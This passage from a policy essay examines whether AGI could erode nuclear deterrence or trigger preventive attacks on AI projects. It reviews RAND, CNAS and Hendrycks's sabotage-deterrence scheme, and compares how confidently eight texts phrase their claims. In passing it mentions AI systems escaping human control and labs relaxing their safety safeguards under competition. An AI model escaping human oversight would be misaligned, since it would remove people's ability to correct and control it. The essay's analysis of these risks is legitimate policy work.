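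In 2026 the discussion shifted further toward speed. At a Washington roundtable that February, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panelist argued that delay in responding to a nuclear escalation can give diplomats the time they need to talk. The federation contrasted this with the Pentagon's wish to adopt AI quickly, and warned that AI could expose hidden weapons and push their owners to use them first. In April, an article in Foreign Policy (2026), which CNAS listed among its commentary, argued that AI could change the speed and scale of war and that general-purpose systems remain vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

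### How this differs from a wonder weapon

Pimpale's disarming strike works only if several difficult steps succeed at once, but conventional war can endanger nuclear forces without any of them. This can happen even if neither side intends to disarm the other, the technology improves gradually, and the strikes miss most of the nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn wrote that AI could in an extreme case make nuclear war winnable, "but it takes much less to undermine strategic stability." AI only has to cast doubt on whether a state could retaliate at some level of conflict.

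The claim that conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk is much easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's claim about dominance, because it requires showing only that governments might misread attacks on systems that conventional and nuclear forces share, not that AI could find every submarine. Fearon's argument that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike does not apply to this risk, because nobody would be attempting one.

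A state that accidentally destroyed a third of its rival's nuclear launchers would gain little it could use, because the rival could still destroy its cities and would be more likely to do so. Geist and Lohn allow that a rival that feared for its forces might make concessions in a crisis without a fight. But they warn that the same pressure could lead to nuclear war, so a government that tried to exploit it would be taking a large risk for a concession and would not control the outcome.

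Some writers close to the AI community worry about this too. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that ran Pimpale's article, argues that AI could already make people more likely to choose nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

### Whether leaders would really escalate

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, doubt the whole theory. They say its supporters rarely explain why a leader would choose to launch. They reject the usual answer, that a state must use its weapons or lose them, because they think leaders almost always have other options.

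This argument is partly persuasive. A leader who fires all their nuclear weapons to avoid losing them provokes the nuclear retaliation the weapons were meant to prevent. Waiting, moving the weapons or offering a ceasefire would usually be better, particularly if some of the weapons are likely to survive.

Escalation could also begin with less than a full launch. Acton and his co-authors think that in extreme circumstances Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. Kroenig and Massa quote the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who suggests that leaders might see limited nuclear use as their "least bad option." A government might also give commanders permission to launch, or it might prepare missiles to fire at very short notice. Either step would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

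Kroenig and Massa also note that in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, nuclear states used or threatened systems that had both nuclear and conventional roles, and no leader responded with nuclear weapons. More recent events partly support their argument. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at their bases in June 2025. Russia's published policy lists attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, yet Russia did not use them after either attack.

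These cases show that leaders can tolerate more damage to such systems than some theorists feared, but not what would happen in a war between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to think the drones were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Iraq had none in 1991 either. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a long, intense conventional war in which one steadily destroyed the other's missile launchers.

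### Why states do not separate their forces

If the problem is that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, states could separate them. China could keep nuclear warheads off the DF-26 and put its nuclear brigades under their own headquarters. Russia and the United States could build satellites and radars that serve only nuclear missions.

China may prefer to keep its nuclear and conventional forces hard to tell apart. Acton and his co-authors note that separating them might weaken China's ability to deter American attacks on its conventional forces. An American commander may hesitate to destroy a DF-26 that might be nuclear. Kroenig and Massa make the related argument that systems with both roles may, on balance, strengthen stability. But the ambiguity protects these forces only if American leaders are worried enough to hold back. If they attack anyway, China could lose nuclear launchers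 that the ambiguity helped put at risk.

There are also practical reasons. Reorganizing the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, could be difficult, and Acton and his co-authors expect cost to be a large obstacle for Russia. A missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead also lets a country use the same launchers, crews and spare parts for both missions.

For separation to work, the United States would also need some way to know that a DF-26 had no nuclear warhead, and China would be reluctant to let inspectors look. A country that clearly marked its nuclear forces would make them easier to find for anyone who wanted to disarm it. Even complete separation on land would not solve the problem at sea, where hunting attack submarines looks like hunting missile submarines.

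Acton and his co-authors therefore proposed smaller steps, such as banning weapons built only to destroy satellites and requiring the United States and Russia to give notice before moving large numbers of cruise missiles within range of each other's strategic targets. They also wanted New START's successor to count long-range gliding weapons, but the treaty still has no successor. In 2018 they thought even informal agreements were not yet possible, and urged each government to start by teaching its own leaders how an opponent might misread a conventional attack. Acton and his co-authors found that few officials in China or Russia saw accidental escalation as a serious risk, which made leaders in both countries less likely to prepare for it in peacetime and more likely to assume the worst in war.

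## Whether belief in a wonder weapon could itself cause a war

A government could go to war over a weapon that its rival doesn't have and may never get, because leaders act on what they believe. Acton and his co-authors worry about a different kind of war, in which a government misreads a real attack on its radars or missiles. Fearon thinks it unlikely that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. This is compatible with Geist and Lohn's argument that a system for tracking missile launchers only has to look capable to be dangerous.

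In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the speed of progress toward it or the effects of reaching it. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Even if he is right, a war could start earlier if a president or a party leader believed otherwise.

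The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a partial precedent. The US government said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, but after the invasion inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Washington had other motives too, and Iraq could not retaliate against American cities. The case shows that a mistaken belief can help start a war against a weak state, but not that it would do so against China.

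### How a fear could turn into an attack

Mueller says the AI race would cause a war only if it made leaders more interested in using force, for example by frightening them or making them feel invincible, and they then decided that an attack was a good idea despite its drawbacks and risks. He concentrates on this decision because discussions of AI and war often cover only why leaders might want to use force.

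He considers preventive attacks the most relevant kind, in which a state uses force now to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. A state might attack because it feared losing the race, or because it had reached AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly. It could target laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power plants or researchers, using missiles, malware, sabotage or assassination.

In his chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, imagines a state that believes a rival's AI is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. He writes that the perceived need to strike first could become overwhelming, even if the state's information was incomplete. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and talk to each other's officers, but Brundage fears that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or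 months.

Incomplete information would produce many false alarms. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 percent chance that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm its enemies, and that intelligence analysts would detect nine out of ten such cases but raise a false alarm in one out of ten ordinary years. About 11 of every 12 alarms would then be false, even though the analysts were usually right. A leader who thought the danger was enormous might still want to act on a one-in-twelve chance that the threat was real.

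Mueller worries more about a small attack than a large one. Major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. A covert operation against a few data centers might look easy and safe, but the victim could discover who did it and retaliate, and the conflict could grow.

He also points out that China might not want to attack. Its leaders could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to make better use of it. In that case spying on the laboratories would make more sense than destroying them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

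One historical case suggests that fear of a rival's new weapon need not lead to war. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear program and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. President Johnson decided against an attack the following year, even though China really was about to get the weapon American leaders feared and had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

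### Sudden gains and gradual ones

The temptation to launch a preventive attack depends partly on how quickly leaders expect to lose ground. In OpenAI's February 2026 paper on international security, Pruet and colleagues argue that abrupt gains invite preemption and gradual ones do not. A state that expects to lose a little of its deterrent each year gives up little by waiting, and can use the time to build submarines, improve its decoys or steal the new technology. If it expects to lose the whole deterrent next month, it may believe this is its last chance to act.

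Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, uses the same distinction to argue that the danger is smaller than it looks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even where AI makes real discoveries, people will have to validate them and factories will have to make the products. He therefore sees no single moment that would let one country dominate the others.

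Mazarr thinks leaders will be able to see this, and that it will calm them. He notes that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports on Chinese thinking, Chinese experts expect a long competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. But Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. If either government came to expect a sudden, decisive advantage, it might try to damage the other's AI industry.

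The speed of AI progress also affects whether a rival would notice it in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. If the takeoff lasted months to years, China would probably have time to notice an American lead and respond. A sudden leap, perhaps from a better algorithm, might catch China unawares, although such a leap would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

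However, time to respond can make war either less or more likely. China could use it to protect its missiles or to attack American data centers. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan had oil for perhaps two years, and its leaders attacked partly because they could calculate when it would run out. Pruet and colleagues are probably right that sudden gains are more dangerous, but a state may also attack in response to a slow loss that it sees no way to stop.

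### Whether a faster race would be safer

If uncertainty makes leaders assume the worst, one remedy is to get through the uncertain period quickly. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, proposes this in her chapter of a volume written with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", when states don't know what their rivals can do or intend.

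Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals can't be sure it isn't planning to attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in data, code and private computer clusters, where nobody can count it the way they count missiles from satellite images. Kreps blames similar uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

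She also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions and forecast how the other side would react. Even if the two sides used separate systems, common standards for testing them and reporting their results could help both form similar expectations about where a crisis was heading. She suggests voluntary cooperation among governments and companies that build their own platforms, and doesn't expect the United Nations to run such a system.

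Brundage thinks the speed is dangerous. He says companies already cut corners to keep up with one another. When he wrote, outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held one back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage expects governments to face the same pressure as they adopt AI for national security.

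One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and cause great harm before people understand what is happening. Brundage compares it to the 2010 stock market flash crash.

Kreps and Brundage also assume different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Speeding up looks more attractive if the alternative is decades of suspicion than if AGI is already close.

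A hypothetical example shows where they disagree. Suppose each month before AGI carries a 0.5 percent chance of war. The total chance would be about 59 percent over 15 years but only about 17 percent over three, so a shorter race would be much safer. But if racing faster raised the monthly risk to 2.5 percent, the three-year race would be about as dangerous as the 15-year one. Kreps's argument also depends on the risk falling once AGI arrives, and Brundage gives reasons to expect it to rise.

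Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state that revealed its progress while its rival cheated could end up worse off, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She therefore proposes building transparency in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use. The volume's editors say the choice between Kreps's view and Brundage's will probably depend partly on whether competition makes such openness less likely.

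Openness could also confirm a fear. If Beijing could see that an American laboratory was six months from a real breakthrough in finding submarines, it would have more reason to attack than if it were guessing. In late 1961 the United States revealed that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear missiles, after years in which many Americans had believed it was behind. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later, partly because Nikita Khrushchev wanted to close the gap.

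In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe even see a benefit in uncertainty. They expect any lead to be short and its size unclear, which gives the leader less reason to try anything dramatic. Kreps's argument works best when the feared weapon doesn't exist, because openness can then show that the fear is unfounded.

### Three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller asks how a state could persuade its rivals not to attack its AI projects. He sorts the options into three approaches that correspond to denial, punishment and positive incentives in deterrence theory.

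A state can deny its enemy success by shooting down incoming missiles, hiding or hardening its AI facilities, or spreading its work across many sites so that losing a few matters little. These measures don't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat, but the state must pay for most of them in advance. They can also slow its own AI research, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Mueller adds that denial works poorly against methods that cost very little, such as some cyberattacks, because an attacker loses almost nothing by trying.

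A state can instead threaten to punish an attacker. For the United States, which already has powerful armed forces, this may cost less than protecting every data center. But threatening to respond in kind may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for crippling the leader's. The state therefore has to threaten something worse than the original attack, and its rival has to believe it. Nuclear retaliation is a believable answer to a devastating attack on American infrastructure, but not to a corrupted training run. The victim may also have nobody to punish if it can't prove who corrupted the run.

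The remaining approach is reassurance, which makes peace more attractive than an attack. Washington and Beijing could exchange technology, let their companies develop some AI together, or be more open about their plans. Mueller thinks this may be more promising for other countries than for China, at least for now. Reputations change slowly, actions matter more than words, and governments can break promises.

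The approaches can conflict, because a state that hides its data centers to protect them from attack also makes it harder for rivals to check what it is doing. Some steps avoid this problem. Better ways to trace cyberattacks strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone, and backup facilities don't help a state invade its neighbor.

Mueller advises a country leading the AGI race to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. But he recognizes that the US government has little control over what people hear. Companies have strong incentives to make large claims because they want investment. Officials in Beijing may take an executive's claim that AGI will bring total dominance as a warning, even if investors treat it as salesmanship.

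### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using the fear of a rival's AI as a source of stability, under a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state made an aggressive attempt to get superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly degrading AI training and go as far as physically destroying data centers. If each government expected this response, none would make the attempt.

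The scheme's proponents present it partly as a prediction. They wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect it to become "the default regime" as nations realize that sabotage is possible. They want the United States to prepare for it by making its threats clear. They also hope the threat of sabotage will discourage reckless projects and so reduce the danger of an AI escaping human control.

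RAND replied within weeks of the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published on March 13, assessed the scheme and its implications for AI policy. Mazarr later summarized their main objections:

- The threat isn't credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.
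- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.
- The threat may not stop the race. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.
- Each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, and misjudgments would become much more likely.

The objection about credibility is weaker if sabotage can be selective, because an attacker might only have to corrupt the one training run that worried it, not hit hundreds of sites. But the attacker would have to know which run that was, and secret sabotage deters nobody unless the victim discovers it. A government might also blame sabotage for an AI failure caused by a programming error.

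*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that the scheme depends on nations seeing one another's progress and that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's proponents acknowledge. This makes false beliefs especially dangerous, because a government that mistakenly thinks its rival has made an AI breakthrough has promised to act under a sabotage regime, whereas under ordinary nuclear deterrence it can wait and find out more.

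Mazarr also objects to the comparison with mutual assured destruction because he thinks it inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence. That deterrence made a first strike futile, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on striking first to keep the peace. They can reply that sabotaging a computer system is much less destructive than a nuclear attack, so a government could threaten it more believably. This reply is strongest for covert hacking and weakest for bombing.

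Brundage would also keep military action as a last resort, but only against states that had broken agreed safety and security standards, so governments would know in advance what might trigger an attack. However, no such standards exist yet, and inspectors would need a way to verify compliance. Brundage suggests accounting for how companies and governments use their most advanced chips, so that any unexplained computing power is too small to matter.

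### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller build their AGI Rideout strategy on the idea that a government has less reason to attack if it thinks it could survive losing the race to AGI. They say the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI is driving an all-out race that poses serious risks for the United States. They want Washington to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep its options open in a world with advanced AI, but they don't offer a way to win the race or slow it down.

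The name comes from nuclear planning, in which a force with a second-strike capability can "ride out" an attack. In the 1950s a surprise attack might have destroyed American bombers at their bases, so commanders had reason to launch them early. Submarines and hardened silos reduced that pressure. A president whose weapons would survive an attack could wait to find out whether a warning was real, and the Soviet Union had less to gain from attacking first.

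Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack could not cripple it, and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. A president who knew that American forces could cope with an unexpected Chinese capability would not have to treat every rumor of one as an emergency.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because planners in the 1950s knew what a nuclear explosion would do and could calculate how thick a silo had to be. Planners today cannot design a defense specifically for a wonder weapon that nobody can describe. But many of the likely countermeasures, such as more submarines at sea, isolated command networks and spare data centers, would help against a range of threats.

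A stronger objection is that American resilience reassures only Americans. Chinese leaders would still have to decide whether their own forces could survive an American lead, and some of Washington's preparations might frighten them. For example, excellent American defenses against AI-designed missiles might also work against China's retaliatory missiles. The strategy would therefore reduce the risk of a war that the United States started out of fear, but might do less to prevent one that China started.

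Mazarr addresses the other side's fears more directly in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, improve its intelligence about foreign AI, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part of the strategy is making all of society resilient to AI-enabled threats, including by protecting power grids and computer networks and training people for disasters.

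He chose this emphasis because he thinks the more immediate danger is a series of smaller crises, such as terrorists using AI to make a lethal pathogen or AI systems escaping human control. Neither would give China or the United States dominance, and attacking the other country's data centers would not solve them.

Mazarr recommends public openness, but also hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and these recommendations conflict in the way Mueller identified. A promise not to attack is also hard to verify, but a government that broke it would damage its reputation with allies.

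### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI to find out how officials might react. RAND says they simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Participants receive a scenario that combines an acute crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. They discuss what it means, with someone playing the national security adviser, and recommend a response. In Cyber Surprise, published in March 2026, the crisis was a Chinese cyber breakthrough.

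The scenario combines the two things that worry Mitre, a sudden weapon and a rival who gets it first. In Two Moonshots, another exercise in the series, Predd and colleagues found a link between belief in a first-mover advantage and a more aggressive response. This fits Mueller's argument that expectations drive behavior, but the causation might run the other way. People who already favor a hard line against China may be more willing to believe that AGI will be decisive.

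An exercise that begins with a crisis also can't show how often real leaders would conclude that they were in one. Its participants only recommend a policy, while a president who ordered an attack would have to live with the retaliation. To study false beliefs, RAND could give several groups the same ambiguous intelligence, with a real breakthrough behind it in some games and none in others. The organizers could then see how often players attacked over a weapon that didn't exist, and what information would have stopped them.

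In a proposal for CNAS, Stokes suggests an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from reaching AGI. The exercise could examine the threshold that Mazarr says nobody has defined. Players would have to say what evidence they would need before moving from diplomacy to hacking, or from hacking to bombs. They might find that no realistic evidence would be enough. Washington would need to handle the exercise carefully, because Chinese officials who learned of it could take it as preparation for an attack. A team playing China's leaders would help American officials see how their precautions looked from Beijing.

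Real officials could also ask each other questions. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In early October the channel was still new, and the next exchange was due by November.

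Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubts that a hotline could keep up with a flash war. Suspicion about a research project would usually build over weeks or months, which leaves time to talk. But a government would deny having a secret weapon whether or not it had one, so a denial would calm a rival only if the rival could check it.

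## How confident each side sounds, and why

Leaders may act on a claim about AGI even if it is wrong, so it matters how sure the writers sound. The table compares eight texts, chosen because each makes a central claim about AI and national power. This small sample doesn't measure how either community writes in general. Modal verbs, such as "will", "could" or "might", show how sure the writer is.

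| Text | Date | Key claim | Modal verb | Conditions | Nuclear retaliation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | June 2024 | "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent" | "would", after "seems likely" | One side leads on superintelligence | Yes, in three paragraphs | No |
| SCSP | January 2025 | "can secure dominance for the next century" | "can" | Washington funds and protects AGI programs | No | No |
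| Mitre | March 2025 | "AGI might enable a significant first-mover advantage" | "might" | AGI exists | Only retaliation by cyberattack | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | "Some superweapons might erode mutual assured destruction outright" | "might" | One state alone has superintelligence | Yes, briefly | No |
| Drexel, CNAS | April 2025 | "promises to revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons" | None ("promises to") | Armed forces use AI in all operations | Only as a comparison | No |
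| Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues | September 2025 | "AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability" (editors' summary) | "will not" | The rival protects its forces | Yes, throughout | No |
| Pimpale, Foundation for American Innovation | June 2026 | "might enable a single superpower leading in AI to achieve nuclear primacy" | "might" | A large AI lead makes weapons much cheaper | Yes, throughout | No |
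| Stokes, CNAS | August 2026 | "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" | "would not" | AGI exists or is imminent | Not in the summary or introduction | No |

### The same verb for different claims

In the table, both think tanks and AI writers range from cautious to bold. Mitre, Pimpale, and Hendrycks and his co-authors all use "might", while Aschenbrenner, SCSP and Drexel use bolder wording. The flattest denial that AGI would end nuclear vulnerability appears in a RAND publication.

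The writers differ more in what they think might happen. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that prevents a cyberattack in return, while Pimpale uses the same verb for the loss of nuclear deterrence, a much larger claim. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance. Their examples of subnuclear weapons include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Mitre's cyberstrike and Drexel's revolution in warfare also fit the subnuclear category. SCSP doesn't describe its century of dominance, so it could be either.

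Some writers hedge one claim and state another flatly. Hendrycks and his co-authors use "might" when discussing superweapons, but they write that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects." They also call losing control of AI "highly likely" if people let it automate its own development at full speed. Their sabotage scheme depends heavily on how states would react, so the "might" about superweapons makes the paper look more cautious than its argument is.

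Claims can also become more certain when someone else summarizes them. In their introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the editors write that Fearon thinks AGI "is unlikely to repeal the core logic of the nuclear age." In their one-sentence summary of the same chapter, they replace "unlikely" with "will not".

Something similar happened to Mitre. The Washington Times began its report on his testimony by saying that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for "the sudden emergence" of wonder weapons in cyberspace, and quoted his "might" further down. It also attributed the warning to RAND, although Mitre had written that his opinions were his alone.

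*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes a wonder weapon that can override cyber defenses, disable command systems and "generally overwhelm, outwit, and outperform any enemy system." The next sentence uses the comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The article calls all this only "certainly possible", but it applies RAND's term to something far more powerful than the weapon Mitre described to the Senate.

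### What "likely" and "might" leave open

None of the eight writers puts a number on the central claim. "Might" is compatible with a chance of 1 percent or 40 percent.

US intelligence agencies ran into this problem decades ago. In 1951 they called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The agencies' scale now defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, and it doesn't include "might" or "could".

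On that scale, Aschenbrenner's "seems likely" would mean that superintelligence has a better than even chance of defeating a nuclear deterrent. The editors' "unlikely" would leave at least a 20 percent chance that AGI ends the nuclear standoff, which is surely not what they meant, since they also call the obstacles "insurmountable". Neither was using the agencies' definitions, and a reader who applied them would think Fearon's case is much weaker than it is.

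Words like "likely" and "might" are harder to compare when some claims are conditional. Aschenbrenner's "likely" applies only if one side gets superintelligence far enough ahead of the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 30 percent chance that one state would then have a two-year lead, and a 65 percent chance that such a lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent. The chance of all three is about 10 percent, so that person could honestly write "likely" about the last step and "might" about the whole sequence. This may explain some of the apparent difference in confidence between Aschenbrenner and Mitre, though Mitre never addressed whether any lead could defeat nuclear forces.

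Hendrycks and colleagues cite a risk limit from the Manhattan Project when they discuss losing control of AI. Some scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near that standard with AI, and fear that a race could push officials into accepting a risk above 10 percent. They give no estimate of how likely a superweapon is, so officials can't use the paper to weigh the danger of building superintelligence against the danger of a rival having it alone.

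### Nuclear retaliation and the policies

The three AI writers in the table all make a claim about nuclear forces. Among the think tank writers, only Fearon examines whether those forces would survive. Mitre, SCSP, Drexel and Stokes make their central claims without settling that question. This makes them sound more careful than Aschenbrenner, but leaving submarines out of a report doesn't mean the writer judged that they would stay hidden.

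The space given to the problem varies just as much among the AI writers. Pimpale covers it in a whole article, as Fearon does in a chapter, and they reach opposite conclusions. Hendrycks and his co-authors cover how AI might defeat nuclear forces in part of one paragraph. CNAS put its work on nuclear survivability in *Averting AI Armageddon*, so an official who read only its AGI report could miss it.

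The papers differ more in the policies they recommend than in the verbs they use, and the policy differences don't follow the split between the two communities. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States "must win" and calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Drexel makes a similar "must" claim in a piece published by CNAS. He wants decisive technical superiority over China and sees no better alternative to the race. Mitre asked the government only to plan.

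SCSP's memo recommended Manhattan-style programs. Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which SCSP's founder Eric Schmidt wrote with Hendrycks and Wang, argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The three expected China to spot such a site by satellite and act before the United States could dictate terms. They wrote that the typical result would be "extreme escalation".

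SCSP wants programs that acquire AGI for national security, while the project that Schmidt and his co-authors reject would aim at a strategic monopoly. Beijing might not distinguish between the two, especially after reading SCSP's promise of a century of dominance.

These recommendations seem to depend less on how likely each writer thinks a superweapon is than on what each expects China to do. Aschenbrenner assumes that China will make an all-out effort whatever the United States does, so he sees little for Washington to gain from holding back. Drexel expects Beijing to refuse serious cooperation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to sabotage any American attempt at a monopoly.

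### Why the texts sound as they do

RAND's peer review probably discourages unsupported claims, but it can't fully explain the wording of the two RAND texts in the table. Fearon's chapter received only light editing, and Mitre states in a footnote that his testimony is not a research publication. Review may have influenced the testimony indirectly, since Mitre drew it from an earlier RAND paper.

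Mitre and SCSP both addressed people in power in early 2025, but SCSP sounds much more confident, so writing for the government doesn't by itself make an author cautious. Mitre only needed to say that something "might" happen, because it was asking senators to take a possibility seriously. SCSP wanted an incoming president to pay for several large programs, which gave it a reason to promise a large return. Its memo also named no individual author whose reputation would suffer if the promise failed.

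Officials also have limited attention. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy and a RAND board member, makes this case in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, where he urges much more effort on using today's systems "without deferring to some uncertain future." His interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and the White House, asked about the trade-off between that work and preparing for far more powerful AI. An adviser whose readers face this trade-off every week has little to gain from firmly predicting a superweapon that may never exist.

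Professional background probably affects which difficulties a writer notices. Mitre spent more than a decade at the Department of Defense, where his work included strategy and developing scenarios. His list of five problems works much like the scenarios planners use to prepare for events they can't forecast. Pimpale has a degree in computer science and engineering and used to test AI systems. His article for the Foundation for American Innovation discusses sensors and manufacturing costs in detail, and he says in it that he will touch on politics only lightly. Fearon, a political scientist, spends more time on organizations and crises.

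An author's background doesn't reliably predict how confident they sound, though. Pimpale, the engineer, concludes with "might", while Aschenbrenner, who studied economics, mathematics and statistics, concludes with "likely". Pimpale's tone also varies. His earlier essay is titled *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, but the heading directly below the title is "AI Can Enable a Nuclear Counterforce Strike".

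Military publishers also print bold forecasts. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and writes that it "will result in an immediate and total disruption to strategic thought." Aschenbrenner at least admits that unknown frictions could slow things down.

### Where the two communities overlap

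Some of the strongest doubts about AI dominance have appeared in outlets the AI community reads. 80,000 Hours, whose audience includes many people who want to work on AI risk, published the long interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Luisa Rodriguez summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with the same readers.

The forum also carried *Against Aschenbrenner*, which argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how governments talk about threats to human survival. Leaders can present such a threat as a danger to their own nation, which favors military force and deterrence, or as a danger to all of humanity. Sears thought governments failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because the national version dominated. On this view, Aschenbrenner's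 confidence is a risk because it encourages governments to treat AI as a contest.

Money connects the communities too. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, RAND discloses that its AGI initiative uses income from its own operations and philanthropic gifts. The donors, or the groups that recommended the gifts, include these:

- Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk.
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which has worked closely with Open Philanthropy.
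- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in AI companies and supported AI safety groups.
- Founders Pledge and Longview, which advise wealthy donors.

RAND says that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations." The volume gives this some support, since it includes both Brundage's warning that unchecked competition invites disaster, which many of these donors probably share, and Fearon's rejection of the wonder weapon as a basis for policy.

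RAND's assurance covers findings and recommendations, but not the choice of subject. Donors who expected little from AGI would probably not fund a program on it, so philanthropy may have influenced how much RAND writes about AGI without changing what any author concludes. Outsiders cannot measure that effect from a list of donors, particularly one without amounts.

People also move between the two worlds. CNAS thanked Winter-Levy of Carnegie and Romeo Dean for comments on drafts of its report on global computing power. Dean co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly. The acknowledgment doesn't mean that either reader agreed with the report, but it shows that CNAS sought comments from people with very different expectations about AI. The think tanks also share authors. Colin Kahl, who co-wrote the CNAS report on AI and nuclear forces, wrote an article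 with Mitre in July 2025 that describes five separate AI races between the United States and China.

### Claims without mechanisms and claims without tests

Aschenbrenner's main fault is that he confidently predicts victory without explaining how it would happen. He writes that a war between a state with superintelligence and a nuclear power without it "would simply be no contest", but he never works through a disarming strike. SCSP's promise of dominance has the same fault.

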